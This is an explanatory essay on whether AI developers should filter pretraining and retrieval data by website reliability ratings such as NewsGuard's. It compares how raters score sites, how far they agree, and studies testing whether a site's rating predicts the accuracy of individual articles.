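# Should AI training and retrieval filter sources by reliability ratings?

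## What source reliability ratings are and how a model developer could use them

A source reliability rating is a score that a company, research group or community of volunteers gives a whole website for how far readers can trust it. Advertisers use these scores to decide where to advertise, and some schools and libraries show them beside search results. Since 2023 the American rating company NewsGuard has also offered its scores to developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer could use them to choose which pages to train a model on, which to give it before it answers a question, and which to have it cite. Whether developers should do this has become a political question as well as a technical one.

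Rating whole sources is appealing because the web has too many articles to check one by one. Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, used four monthly snapshots of a public archive of news pages. The snapshots held 103 million articles, but the researchers mapped only about 17,000 English-language news sources from them. A staff of journalists can review thousands of websites, and NewsGuard (2026) reports that it has scored more than 13,000 news and information sites. Heuer and Glassman (2024), in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, give two further reasons to judge sites instead of articles. Starting a new website costs more than publishing an article, and a site can be rated before it publishes its next false story.

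Human raters cannot cover every site or keep every score current, as Burdisso and colleagues point out. Most of the web is unrated. In a guide for teachers who used NewsGuard's scores in class, Microsoft warned that a score applies to an entire site, not to each article on it, and that a site without a score is not necessarily bad.

### How four raters judge a website

The journalist Steven Brill and the former *Wall Street Journal* publisher Gordon Crovitz launched NewsGuard in 2018. The company employs journalists as analysts. Under its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, an analyst checks a site against nine criteria, asks the publisher for comment before failing the site on any of them, and sends the draft to editors for review. A site receives all of a criterion's points or none.

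| NewsGuard criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
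| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical information | 5 |

NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 out of 100 as unreliable. A site can lose points without publishing anything false. Sibarium (2026) reported in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* that NewsGuard gave the *Washington Free Beacon*, the conservative outlet that ran the article, 80 points. It deducted 7.5 points because the site named its owner only on its terms-of-service page, and 12.5 because the site advanced a conservative point of view without disclosing it.

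A developer who cares only about accuracy would have to work from the individual criteria, because the total score mixes accuracy with openness about who runs the site. A site that fails the first criterion, on false content, loses 22 points. NewsGuard lists that failure as a reason to fail the second criterion too, which brings the loss to 40. Yet a site that failed both and passed the other seven would score exactly 60 and avoid the "unreliable" label. A site with no false stories could get that label if it published no corrections, mixed news with opinion, and hid its owner, its editor and its writers, because it would lose 42.5 points and score 57.5. The Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* passes the false-content criterion, according to Sibarium, but scores 44.5.

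Outright falsehood is rarely the problem at ordinary local outlets. Spotlight PA's analysis of Pennsylvania news sites found that 99.4 per cent passed NewsGuard's criterion on false content, but only 70 per cent passed the one on gathering and presenting information responsibly.

Heuer and Glassman object that NewsGuard's criteria, though widely used, lack an empirical basis. They watched journalists and members of a German state parliament assess live news sites, and derived eleven criteria from their behavior. Six are hard for a dishonest publisher to manipulate, including a site's content, the sources it relies on and its reputation. Ownership and advertising are not among the six. The risk of manipulation matters more once AI companies use the scores, because a propagandist who wants to reach a chatbot's users has a new reason to add a plausible "About us" page.

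Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) publishes two scores. One measures factual reporting and runs from 0, the best, to 10. MBFC's *Methodology* weights failed fact checks at 40 per cent of this score, sourcing at 25 per cent, transparency at 25 per cent and one-sidedness at 10 per cent. A site with component scores of 4, 6, 7 and 6 receives 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which MBFC labels "Mixed". The other score, for credibility, combines the factual rating with points for political moderation, traffic and age, and deducts points where a government restricts the press. In MBFC's worked examples, the *Bangkok Post* and a site called *The Daily Defender* each earn one point for factual reporting, but the *Bangkok Post* totals 5 points and is rated medium credibility, while *The Daily Defender* totals 2 and is rated low. The difference comes entirely from political moderation, traffic and age,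 so a developer who filtered by MBFC's credibility score would be filtering partly by popularity.

Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) reviews at least ten headlines and five full stories per site, and leaves most of the fact-checking to outside organisations. Its *About This Data* lists 6,000 sources as high credibility, 1,477 as medium and 3,160 as low. Academics rely heavily on these ratings, and MBFC cites a count of 372 scholarly papers that refer to it.

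Ad Fontes Media, which publishes a well-known chart of media bias, starts by rating individual articles. According to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*, three analysts, who identify as left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning respectively, each score an article for reliability and bias, then discuss any differences and average their scores. The company has rated more than 94,600 articles and programmes this way and combined the results into scores for over 4,770 sources, about 2,950 of them websites or print publications. The articles come from the most prominent positions on each site, so the sample is weak evidence about the less prominent pages that a web crawler also collects. Low-quality articles count for more than good ones in the combined score, but Ad Fontes keeps the formula secret. To earn the company's seal of approval, a source needs a reliability score of at least 36 and a bias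 score within 12 points of the centre, according to Ad Fontes Media's *Certified Reliable News Sources*.

Since 2018, volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia have kept a list of sources whose reliability they repeatedly debate. They settle each case by public discussion and rate sources as generally reliable, marginally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated (editors should almost never cite them) or blacklisted (mainly sites that people have spammed into articles). The ratings can depend on topic and date. Editors consider Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science but don't extend that rating to its other coverage. They accept the technology site CNET for the years before October 2020 but not from November 2022, when it began to publish error-filled articles written by AI. A single number per site cannot record these distinctions. The editors also don't intend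 the list as a ban on sites, but an automatic filter would turn it into one.

### Pretraining and retrieval

Web pages reach a language model by two routes, training and retrieval. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer assembles a large body of text, much of it from the web, and the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage. After each round of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make its next predictions slightly better. The finished model contains these parameters but not the documents, so it usually cannot trace a claim back to its source page, and the developer cannot simply remove one site's influence. In the shorter stages that follow, known as fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on selected examples of good answers.

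When a user asks a question, retrieval software searches the web or a database and passes the text of selected pages to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Microsoft‘s Bing Chat*, AlgorithmWatch described Microsoft's chatbot Copilot as collecting search results and summarising them. A change to the retrieval rules takes effect with the next question, and the developer can reverse it just as fast, whereas a change to the pretraining data takes effect only in the next model the developer trains.

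### Where a developer can apply a rating

The bluntest use of ratings is to filter out every document whose source scores below a threshold, in pretraining or retrieval. The developer must also decide what to do with unrated sources, and this choice can matter more than the threshold. A blocklist removes only sites with bad scores, so it keeps unrated sites, while an allowlist keeps only sites with good scores and so drops unrated ones. In pretraining, an allowlist of news sites would throw away nearly the whole web.

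NewsGuard runs its own allowlist for NewsGuard AI, a chatbot it launched in June 2026 that draws on an inventory of more than 12,000 sites. It excludes any site that promotes provably false claims, is run by a hostile foreign power, or scores below 60. The first rule closes the gap described above, where a site could publish falsehoods and still reach the threshold. The filter applies only to retrieval. Brill told Stelter, in *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem*, that the company does not store publishers' articles or train on them.

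Weighting sites by rating is less drastic than excluding those below a cutoff. During pretraining, a developer can show the model documents from high-rated sites several times and documents from low-rated sites once, or less often than random sampling would. Low-rated sites stay in the training data, so a half-point difference in rating doesn't determine whether a site is included.

A developer can also keep every document and attach a source label, a line of text stating where the document came from or how reliable its source is. The model may then learn that some kinds of site make some kinds of claim, which it cannot learn from documents that are filtered out. Other labels are meant for human readers. According to NewsGuard, its browser extension has displayed its scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite since May 2026. The extension runs on the subscriber's computer, so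 it does not change what those models read, and it involves no licence to OpenAI or Google.

In retrieval, the software that sorts search results can move high-rated sites up the list. Under a three-year agreement with Microsoft, NewsGuard provided data for promoting trustworthy sources in Bing's ordinary search results and Microsoft News. With a chatbot, re-ranking can have nearly the same effect as removing low-rated sites, because the model typically reads only the first few results.

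Finally, a developer can let the model read anything but cite only sites above the threshold. The answer's citations will then look reliable, but a false claim from a low-rated page can still shape the text, and the reader won't see a citation showing where it came from.

### What NewsGuard sells and who has bought it

NewsGuard launched "NewsGuard for AI" on 15 February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT (NewsGuard, 2023). It combined the site ratings with Misinformation Fingerprints, a catalogue of specific false claims in circulation, and later reports often confuse the two. NewsGuard proposed that developers use the ratings as a signal in "supervised learning", which suggests fine-tuning more than pretraining, and that they show users the scores beside cited sources. NewsGuard's *Detox Your AI* now advertises a wider offer, with ratings of 35,000 sources for use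 in both "model training and RAG processes" and for avoiding citations of unreliable sites.

In March 2025, NewsGuard introduced a narrower product called FAILSafe (NewsGuard, 2025). It combines a blocklist of websites and accounts that take part in Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations with a feed of the false stories they spread. The company had just reported on one such operation, the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which ran about 150 web domains. A developer needs much less trust in NewsGuard's judgment to use FAILSafe than to use the full ratings, which depend partly on how a newspaper labels its opinion columns. Whether a site belongs to a covert state network is a question of fact, though sometimes a hard one.

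Microsoft is the only large AI developer documented as having been a customer for the site ratings. In 2023 NewsGuard listed Bing Chat, the chatbot that became Copilot, among the Microsoft products that used its data, and quoted a Microsoft vice-president in support. NewsGuard's *Microsoft’s Copilot* (2024) describes a partnership that let Copilot refer in its output to both the ratings and the Fingerprints, NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims. There is also some evidence that Microsoft used NewsGuard data in training. In a July 2023 statement from NewsGuard (2023), Brill said that Microsoft "has shown with Bing Chat that this training works". But The Blaze quoted NewsGuard as saying that Microsoft had trained the model with the Fingerprints. None of these accounts shows that Microsoft chose pretraining data by site score.

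That relationship seems to have ended. *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard*, a late 2025 article in The Daily Wire, a conservative site that NewsGuard rates as unreliable, quotes a Microsoft spokesman as saying that the company "did not renew our contract with NewsGuard". The article was about a search tool for schools, and the spokesman did not say whether the contract had also covered Copilot.

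In June 2026 NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told Sibarium that "AI companies do not license our data about domestic news sites." He said the AI industry had used NewsGuard's data only through FAILSafe, though AI companies were welcome to license the rest. This seems to conflict with NewsGuard's own account of Copilot, which predates FAILSafe by a year. Perhaps Skibinski meant current customers. Anthropic and Microsoft both told Sibarium that they do not train models on NewsGuard data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not reply. NewsGuard does not disclose its clients, so it is not publicly known who buys FAILSafe or whether OpenAI or Google uses the ratings. NewsGuard sells filtering by its full ratings and uses it in its own chatbot, but no large developer is publicly confirmed to be using it now.

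### The argument for filtering

Supporters of filtering can fairly point out that developers already choose what their models read. In a comment to the US Federal Trade Commission, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued that every AI system reflects subjective design choices at every stage, and that no "unaltered" baseline exists. EFF was opposing government control of those choices and was not recommending any rater. If EFF is right, a developer who ignores source ratings will select pages by some other rule, and ratings only need to do better than that rule. The argument that ratings do better has five premises.

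1. **Raters agree.** Different raters, with different methods, give the same sites similar scores. Otherwise the effect of a filter depends on which rater the developer happens to choose.
2. **Ratings predict article-level accuracy.** An article from a high-rated site is more likely to be true and not misleading than an article from a low-rated one, by a wide enough margin to justify discarding the second article unread.
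3. **The errors are not politically lopsided.** Where raters misjudge a site, the mistakes do not fall mainly on the left or mainly on the right. A gap between the average scores of left-leaning and right-leaning sites would not settle this, because the sites may also differ in accuracy.
4. **Filtering improves truthfulness.** A model makes a larger share of true statements with the filter than the same model makes without it. This could hold for retrieval and fail for pretraining.
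5. **The gain outweighs the cost, and no better signal is available.** The cost includes the accurate pages that a filter discards. It also includes the raters' contested judgments, over which NewsGuard is already in dispute with federal regulators, and which a widely used model would pass on to people who never chose the rater.

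## Whether different raters agree with one another

Raters agree fairly well on how sites rank against each other, but much less on which sites are good enough to pass a filter. Two raters could put a thousand sites in the same order, yet one might fail a hundred of them and the other five hundred. Both could also be wrong in the same way, so even perfect agreement would not prove the ratings correct.

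### How closely the rankings match

The broadest comparison is *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023), which covers six sets of ratings and 11,520 websites. Lin's team rescaled each set to run from 0 for the worst sites to 1 for the best. Three sets came from NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes. The fourth came from an earlier study in which eight professional fact-checkers scored 60 sites by how much they trusted each one. The fifth came from *Social media sharing by political elites* (Lasser and colleagues, 2022), which combined the lists of several journalistic and academic fact-checking projects. The sixth, the Iffy index, lists only unreliable sites, so Lin's team gave every site on it a 0 and every other site a 1.

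| Rating set | Sites scored | Share of the 11,520 |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | 71% |
| Lasser compilation | 4,767 | 41% |
| MBFC | 3,216 | 28% |
| Iffy index (unreliable sites only) | 1,388 | 12% |
| Ad Fontes (free ratings only) | 283 | 2.5% |
| Eight fact-checkers | 60 | 0.5% |

For each pair of sets, the researchers calculated a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no such relationship. The coefficients ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, or from 0.32 to 0.90 when only the order of the sites was compared. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. That share is about 10 per cent for a correlation of 0.32 and 74 per cent for 0.86, so the phrase "high level of correspondence" describes the top of the range better than the bottom.

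Some of these correlations are based on few sites. NewsGuard and MBFC had 1,691 sites in common, but NewsGuard and the fact-checkers had only 44. A correlation also tends to be high when a sample includes sites as different as Reuters and the conspiracy site Infowars, even if the raters disagree about many of the sites in between. Raters mostly agree about the extremes. NewsGuard failed 88 per cent of the sites on one academic list of fake-news publishers and passed 99 per cent of the sites on a Microsoft list of mainstream outlets, according to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*. A developer who wants to exclude only the worst sites would therefore get similar results from most raters.

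### Combining the raters into one score

Lin's team also combined several raters' scores into a single aggregate rating for each site. Most raters had never looked at most of the sites, so the team first filled the gaps by imputation, which means estimating missing values from the values that are present. Their software learned from sites with several ratings how, for example, an MBFC score helps to predict an Ad Fontes score. It then estimated what Ad Fontes would have given a site that its analysts had never examined. The software repeated this for each set of ratings in turn and left the real scores unchanged.

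The next step was principal component analysis, which compresses many columns of numbers into a few. The first component is the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variation between sites, and a site's position on it, rescaled from 0 to 1, is its PC1 score. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, MSNBC 0.59, the conservative *Daily Caller* 0.47, the left-wing *Daily Kos* 0.41 and the health site Natural News 0.00. PC1 accounts for 68 per cent of the variation in the completed data. If the columns were unrelated, the figure would be about 7 per cent.

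That 68 per cent overstates how far independent raters agree. Some raters score sites on more than one dimension, so the researchers used sixteen columns of scores instead of six. Several of these were averages or minimums of other columns, so they correlate with those columns by construction. Others measured freedom from political bias, so PC1 is not purely a measure of factual reliability. The researchers also filled in the missing scores several times with different settings and kept the version in which the raters' scores correlated best. The imputation method did recover missing values fairly well in simulations where the researchers knew the true values. But the correlations between the original scores are better evidence of agreement because they involve no imputation.

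The public version of PC1 leaves out NewsGuard's scores because NewsGuard does not allow anyone to publish an aggregate that includes them. Lin and colleagues report very similar results with the scores included, but the omission matters for sites that only NewsGuard rated. There are at least 1,806 of these among the 11,520 sites, since the other five sets contain 9,714 entries in total. Their public scores are based on estimates, plus the 1 given to every site not on the Iffy index. That default can be misleading, as with the conspiracy site What Does It Mean, which has a perfect score in the Iffy column because the index does not list it, although the fact-checkers gave it 0.00 and MBFC gave it 0.11.

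Other projects have since built on PC1. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) labels each article with its site's PC1 score for use in a machine-learning classifier. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a larger aggregate covering 24,118 sites, takes a plain average across dozens of lists, including PC1. It also includes MBFC and Ad Fontes separately, so those two raters' judgments count both directly and through PC1.

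### Where the raters draw the line

Many researchers have adopted NewsGuard's threshold of 60. Lin's team applied the equivalent, 0.60, to the other sets. It failed 80 per cent of the sites that the fact-checkers had scored but only 29 per cent of those that Ad Fontes had scored. Part of the gap reflects which sites each had looked at. Only 20 of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were mainstream outlets, while 22 were hyperpartisan and 18 published fake news. Ad Fontes's free ratings mostly covered good sites. Scores for the same site make a fairer comparison, and Lin's team printed some from 2022:

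| Site | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| *HuffPost* | withheld | 0.83 | not rated | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | withheld | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
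| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Raters can disagree widely about the same source. The fact-checkers gave Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, 0.03, close to the bottom of their scale, while MBFC gave it 0.75. Even small differences can change which sources a cutoff excludes. NewsGuard, MBFC and Ad Fontes rated Fox News within four hundredths of one another, but with a cutoff of 0.60, it passes under Ad Fontes and fails under the other two. The *Chicago Tribune* fails only under the fact-checkers. Applying the same cutoff to PC1 would exclude Fox News (0.53) and, by one hundredth, MSNBC.

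None of this makes 0.60 the wrong threshold, but the number has no fixed meaning outside the scale NewsGuard designed it for, so a developer who switches raters has to choose a new one. Even researchers who use NewsGuard's scores use different thresholds. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) classifies sites as low-credibility at 30 or below and as mainstream above 60, which leaves a wide range in neither group.

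### How NewsGuard's scores change over time

A filter's results can also depend on when the developer copied the ratings. In *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) examined monthly copies of NewsGuard's database from March 2019 to September 2024. In that time it grew from 2,375 sources to 12,288, and the average score fell from 71.8 to 63.6 because the newly added sites had low scores, not because existing sites were marked down. NewsGuard reviewed a source every 249 days on average, but a score changed only about every 570 days. Lühring and colleagues judged the database reasonably stable from 2022 onwards, particularly for the United States, France, Italy, Germany and Canada.

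Even a stable database can produce unstable results if a developer or researcher uses a score of 60 to divide sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy. Lühring and colleagues repeated the Lasser study of links shared by politicians on Twitter, using six copies of the database from different dates. With the full 0–100 scores, the results barely changed. With the split at 60, the share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy sites was 2 to 3 per cent under some copies and 8 per cent under another. For the German far-right party AfD, the share roughly doubled under the 2024 copy, almost entirely because the score of the mass-circulation tabloid *Bild* had fallen below 60.

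*Bild* and Breitbart both score near 60 and are linked to very often, so a small change in either score can outweigh hundreds of changes to obscure sites. If a retrieval filter had a cutoff of 60 and *Bild* dropped from 62 to 57, the chatbot could no longer retrieve any of its articles, including those published before the change. Weighting sources by score would avoid that jump. The researchers recommend using the full scores wherever possible and stating which copy of the database a study used.

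Lühring's team also found that 76 per cent of the rated sources are American, and that American sources score lower than others even after allowing for when NewsGuard added them. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard* (2025), a summary of the study from the team's institute, gives average scores of 57 in the United States, 65 in France, 71 in Italy and 77 in Germany and Austria. A threshold of 60 is therefore above the American average and far below the German one. The institute attributes the low American average to small partisan sites with few editorial standards. That is plausible, but NewsGuard's criteria may also suit some countries' press traditions better than others, and Lühring's team advises researchers to check for this when they compare countries.

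Coverage of large news sites looks good. According to Complexity Science Hub, the team checked sources in the United States, Britain and Germany by hand and found almost no news site with substantial traffic missing. But people link to much more than news. In *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, NewsGuard's ratings covered only 16 per cent of the posts that contained a link, and agreement among raters doesn't help with the rest.

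### NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) is a nonprofit that scores news sites on their risk of spreading disinformation, partly so that advertisers can avoid the risky ones. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compared GDI's verdicts with NewsGuard's on 31 Italian outlets, using each organisation's own cut-off (50 for GDI, 60 for NewsGuard).

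| | Fails GDI | Passes GDI |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes NewsGuard** | 7 | 20 |
| **Fails NewsGuard** | 4 | 0 |

The two organisations agreed on 24 of the 31 outlets, or 77 per cent. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because NewsGuard passed 27 of the outlets and GDI passed 20. If each had assigned its passes at random, they would still have agreed about 61 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, is about 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In all seven disagreements, NewsGuard passed an outlet that GDI failed.

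The two organisations disagreed mostly about transparency. Pratelli and Petrocchi matched each organisation's criteria with the closest ones in the other's list and counted how often the verdicts agreed. For 30 of the 31 outlets, the organisations agreed on whether articles were written in neutral terms, and for 29 they agreed on whether headlines were accurate. For only six did they agree on whether the site disclosed its funding. The researchers called this result "very odd". It is surprising because anyone can look up whether a site has a page about its funding, whereas neutrality is a matter of judgment.

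Some of the disagreement may come from how the criteria were matched, because the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) and NewsGuard ask for somewhat different disclosures. GDI expects outlets to publish formal policies. In a report on Germany, it attributed weak scores largely to missing policies and low brand trust, and noted that most sites did not state that their newsrooms were independent of their publishers. The raters also had different backgrounds, since Pratelli and Petrocchi, who had carried out the Italian assessment for GDI themselves, are computer scientists, while NewsGuard employs journalists. The two teams also read different articles at different times.

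The study covered only 31 outlets, but it gives developers another reason to prefer the individual criteria on content to the total score. However, agreement was weaker on whether a site repeatedly publishes false content, which is the criterion that matters most for accuracy. The verdicts on it matched for 71 per cent of outlets, and GDI had no close equivalent. Its nearest criteria were whether an article's event was recent and whether other reliable media had covered it.

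### Why agreement is not proof of accuracy

Lin and colleagues argue that if raters with different criteria arrive at similar rankings, the differences between sites are probably real. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses NewsGuard's scores as arbitrary, because arbitrary scores would not line up with those of Ad Fontes, which starts from individual articles.

The argument is weaker as evidence that the scores are accurate. Suppose that each rater's score for a site is the sum of three parts: the site's true quality *q*, an error *s* that all raters share, and an error *e* peculiar to that rater. If the three parts are unrelated and the raters' own errors are equally large, the correlation between any two raters is

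(Var *q* + Var *s*) / (Var *q* + Var *s* + Var *e*),

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much each part differs from site to site. True quality and shared error enter this formula in exactly the same way. A correlation of 0.8 could mean that quality accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in scores and shared error for none, or that each accounts for 40 per cent. Averaging many raters shrinks *e* but does nothing to *s*. Lin's team concedes the point, noting that any bias present in all the sources will also be present in the aggregate.

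The six sets are likely to share errors because they are far from independent. The Iffy index lists sites that MBFC rated as low-credibility, and Lasser and colleagues used MBFC as one of the lists in their compilation, so three of the six sets depend at least partly on one organisation. MBFC in turn relies on fact-checkers affiliated with the International Fact-Checking Network, and the panel of eight fact-checkers came from the same network. NewsGuard counts false stories identified by others as well as by its own staff. If fact-checkers examine some kinds of site more closely than others, several raters will mark those sites down together.

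The raters also have similar standards for good journalism. Pratelli and Petrocchi found that all nine of NewsGuard's criteria have a counterpart at GDI, and 14 of GDI's 15 have one at NewsGuard. A site that names its writers and publishes corrections will do well with both organisations, whether or not its stories are true. Ratings by ordinary readers offer some reassurance. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) cites earlier work which found that even lay people's trust in sources tracks the assessments of professional fact-checkers. But readers may simply be going by an outlet's reputation, which raters also know.

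Outsiders can do little to check NewsGuard's ratings. The company let Lin's team publish only five example scores, so the table above has gaps. In the conference slides *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), Lühring's team called NewsGuard's database the most comprehensive available but added that "it's not reproducible, and we can't validate it".

Consensus among raters cannot be used to check whether their ratings are accurate. Science Feedback has suggested that a future version of its aggregate could give less weight to raters whose scores are often far from the others. This would help if the outliers were careless, but if the majority shared a mistake, it would reduce the influence of the one rater who had avoided it. Telling these cases apart requires evidence other than site ratings, such as independent checks of individual articles.

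## Whether a site's rating predicts the accuracy of a single article

Few researchers have compared site ratings with independent checks of individual articles, and their results differ. The worst-rated sites spread more falsehoods than the best-rated ones. But in the most detailed study of political news, about two thirds of the articles from low-rated sites were mostly true, and the ratings matched the coders' verdicts on individual articles barely more often than chance.

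Studies comparing site ratings with the accuracy of individual articles are rare because checking articles is slow. *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, 2019) describes a collection of 713,534 articles from 194 outlets, but only the outlets are labeled. Fact-checkers also tend to pick articles that are already attracting attention. Site ratings are available before an article appears, so *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, still classifies posts by the sites they link to. A chatbot answering questions about this morning's news also has to respond before fact-checkers have reviewed the articles.

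Researchers often use a publisher's label in place of labels for its articles. This is convenient, but *Yesterday's News* (2024) points out that the two need not match. How much a mismatch matters for a filter depends on a few quantities.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Call an article flawed if its factual claims are false or misleading, and sound otherwise. Let *w* be the share of a collection that comes from low-rated sites, *L* the share of flawed articles among those, and *H* the share of flawed articles among the rest. The base rate *B*, the share of flawed articles in the whole collection, is then

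*B* = *wL* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

Removing the low-rated sites leaves only the high-rated ones, so the flawed share falls from *B* to *H*. The improvement is

*B* − *H* = *w*(*L* − *H*).

A filter therefore achieves little if low-rated sites supply few of the articles or if *L* and *H* are close. It also removes the sound articles from low-rated sites, which make up *w*(1 − *L*) of the collection.

The likelihood ratio measures how much a low rating should change a developer's opinion of an article. It is the share of all flawed articles that come from low-rated sites, divided by the share of all sound articles that come from them. The odds that an article from a low-rated site is flawed equal the odds for the whole collection multiplied by this ratio, so at a ratio of 1 a low rating does not change the odds. Doctors use the same measure for diagnostic tests, and usually want a ratio of about 10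 before they treat a positive result as strong evidence.

### Political articles from partisan outlets

Park, Mergerson and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, started from Nørregaard's collection. They used NewsGuard to classify the sources as reliable or unreliable and a BuzzFeed list to classify them as left-leaning or right-leaning, then drew 250 articles from each of the four resulting groups. Two doctoral students, one a former professional fact-checker, coded the articles using rules they had developed with a journalism professor. They set aside articles that were politically neutral, impossible to verify or not about American politics, which left 706.

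The coders judged 516 articles mostly true, 169 a mix of true and false, and 21 mostly false. They counted an article as mixed if its headline was misleading or at least one major claim was exaggerated, speculative or out of context. Park's team combined the mixed and mostly false articles into one group, called "flawed" here. They left 44 articles from CNN and NPR, which BuzzFeed's list placed in the political centre, out of the comparison with source ratings.

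| | Flawed | Sound | Total | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rated sources | 118 | 250 | 368 | 32.1% |
| High-rated sources | 72 | 222 | 294 | 24.5% |
| All | 190 | 472 | 662 | 28.7% |

The source's rating agreed with the coders' verdict on 340 articles (118 flawed and 222 sound), or 51 per cent. A developer who filtered this collection by source would discard 250 sound articles to remove 118 flawed ones, and the flawed share would fall only from 29 to 24 per cent. Deleting 368 articles at random would have removed about 106 flawed ones, about a dozen fewer than filtering by rating. The filter removes 62 per cent of the flawed articles and 53 per cent of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.17.

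Leaving out CNN and NPR makes the ratings look slightly worse than they were. NewsGuard rated both as reliable, and the coders found no flawed articles from either. If their 44 articles were included, the filter would cut the flawed share from 27 to 21 per cent, and agreement would rise to 54 per cent.

Averages for the two groups also hide large differences between outlets. These are the twelve outlets with at least 20 coded articles:

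| Outlet | Leaning | NewsGuard rating | Articles | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontPage Magazine* | Right | Low | 23 | 78% |
| Palmer Report | Left | Low | 63 | 75% |
| NewsBusters | Right | High | 79 | 41% |
| CNS News | Right | High | 31 | 32% |
| Infowars | Right | Low | 43 | 30% |
| *National Review* | Right | High | 37 | 24% |
| Breitbart | Right | Low | 80 | 23% |
| Politicus USA | Left | High | 47 | 17% |
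| Bipartisan Report | Left | Low | 76 | 16% |
| Shareblue | Left | Low | 62 | 11% |
| Salon | Left | High | 76 | 5% |
| CNN | Centre | High | 39 | 0% |

The ratings were right about *FrontPage Magazine* and Palmer Report, where readers have good reason to distrust any given article. They predicted accuracy poorly for sites in the middle of the table. NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the mainstream press, had a high rating but nearly twice Breitbart's share of flawed articles. Even Infowars, which most raters put at or near the bottom of their scales, published more than two sound articles on American politics for every flawed one.

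### Left-leaning and right-leaning sources

The ratings predicted accuracy among the left-leaning outlets in this sample but not among the right-leaning ones.

| | Flawed, low-rated sources | Flawed, high-rated sources | Flawed share before filtering | Flawed share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 68 of 210 (32%) | 16 of 139 (12%) | 24% | 12% |
| Right-leaning | 50 of 158 (32%) | 56 of 155 (36%) | 34% | 36% |

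Filtering would halve the share of flawed articles among left-leaning articles and slightly raise it among right-leaning ones, though an increase that small could easily be due to chance. The difference comes from the high-rated sources, since low-rated sources did equally badly on both sides. Right-leaning sources that NewsGuard had passed published flawed articles about three times as often as left-leaning sources it had passed.

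The table's 662 articles come from only seven left-leaning and nine right-leaning outlets, too few to generalise to all partisan media. One outlet on each side also has a large effect on the results. Without Palmer Report, the share of flawed articles at low-rated left-leaning sources drops from 32 to 14 per cent, close to the 12 per cent at high-rated ones. Without NewsBusters, the share is 32 per cent at both low-rated and high-rated right-leaning sources.

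Park and colleagues drew a different conclusion, that the mismatch between source and article labels was much more pronounced on the left. They had compared totals. Low-rated sources supplied 210 left-leaning articles, yet the coders found only 78 flawed left-leaning articles altogether. On the right the totals were closer, but partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, with 108 sound articles at low-rated sources and 56 flawed ones at high-rated sources. Compared article by article, ratings and verdicts agreed 55 per cent of the time on the left and 48 per cent on the right. (The table of totals in the paper also transposes the numbers of sound and flawed right-leaning articles.)

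### How far the political study can be trusted

The sample is limited to articles from the first ten days of February 2018. Because the researchers drew equal numbers from four groups, low-rated sources make up more than half the collection, far more than in most people's reading. The flawed share in each group is therefore more useful to a developer than the filter's overall effect, since the developer can put *L* and *H* into the formula above with a more realistic *w*.

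The definition of "flawed" matters even more. Nearly nine in ten of the flawed articles were mixed, and only 21 were mostly false. The comparison treats the two alike, so a developer who wants to exclude fabricated stories but will tolerate a slanted headline learns little from it. The sample also excludes neutral reporting, which makes up most of what the large news agencies and newspapers publish and is probably where high ratings are most deserved. Almost all the high-rated articles in the sample come from opinionated outlets such as Salon and NewsBusters.

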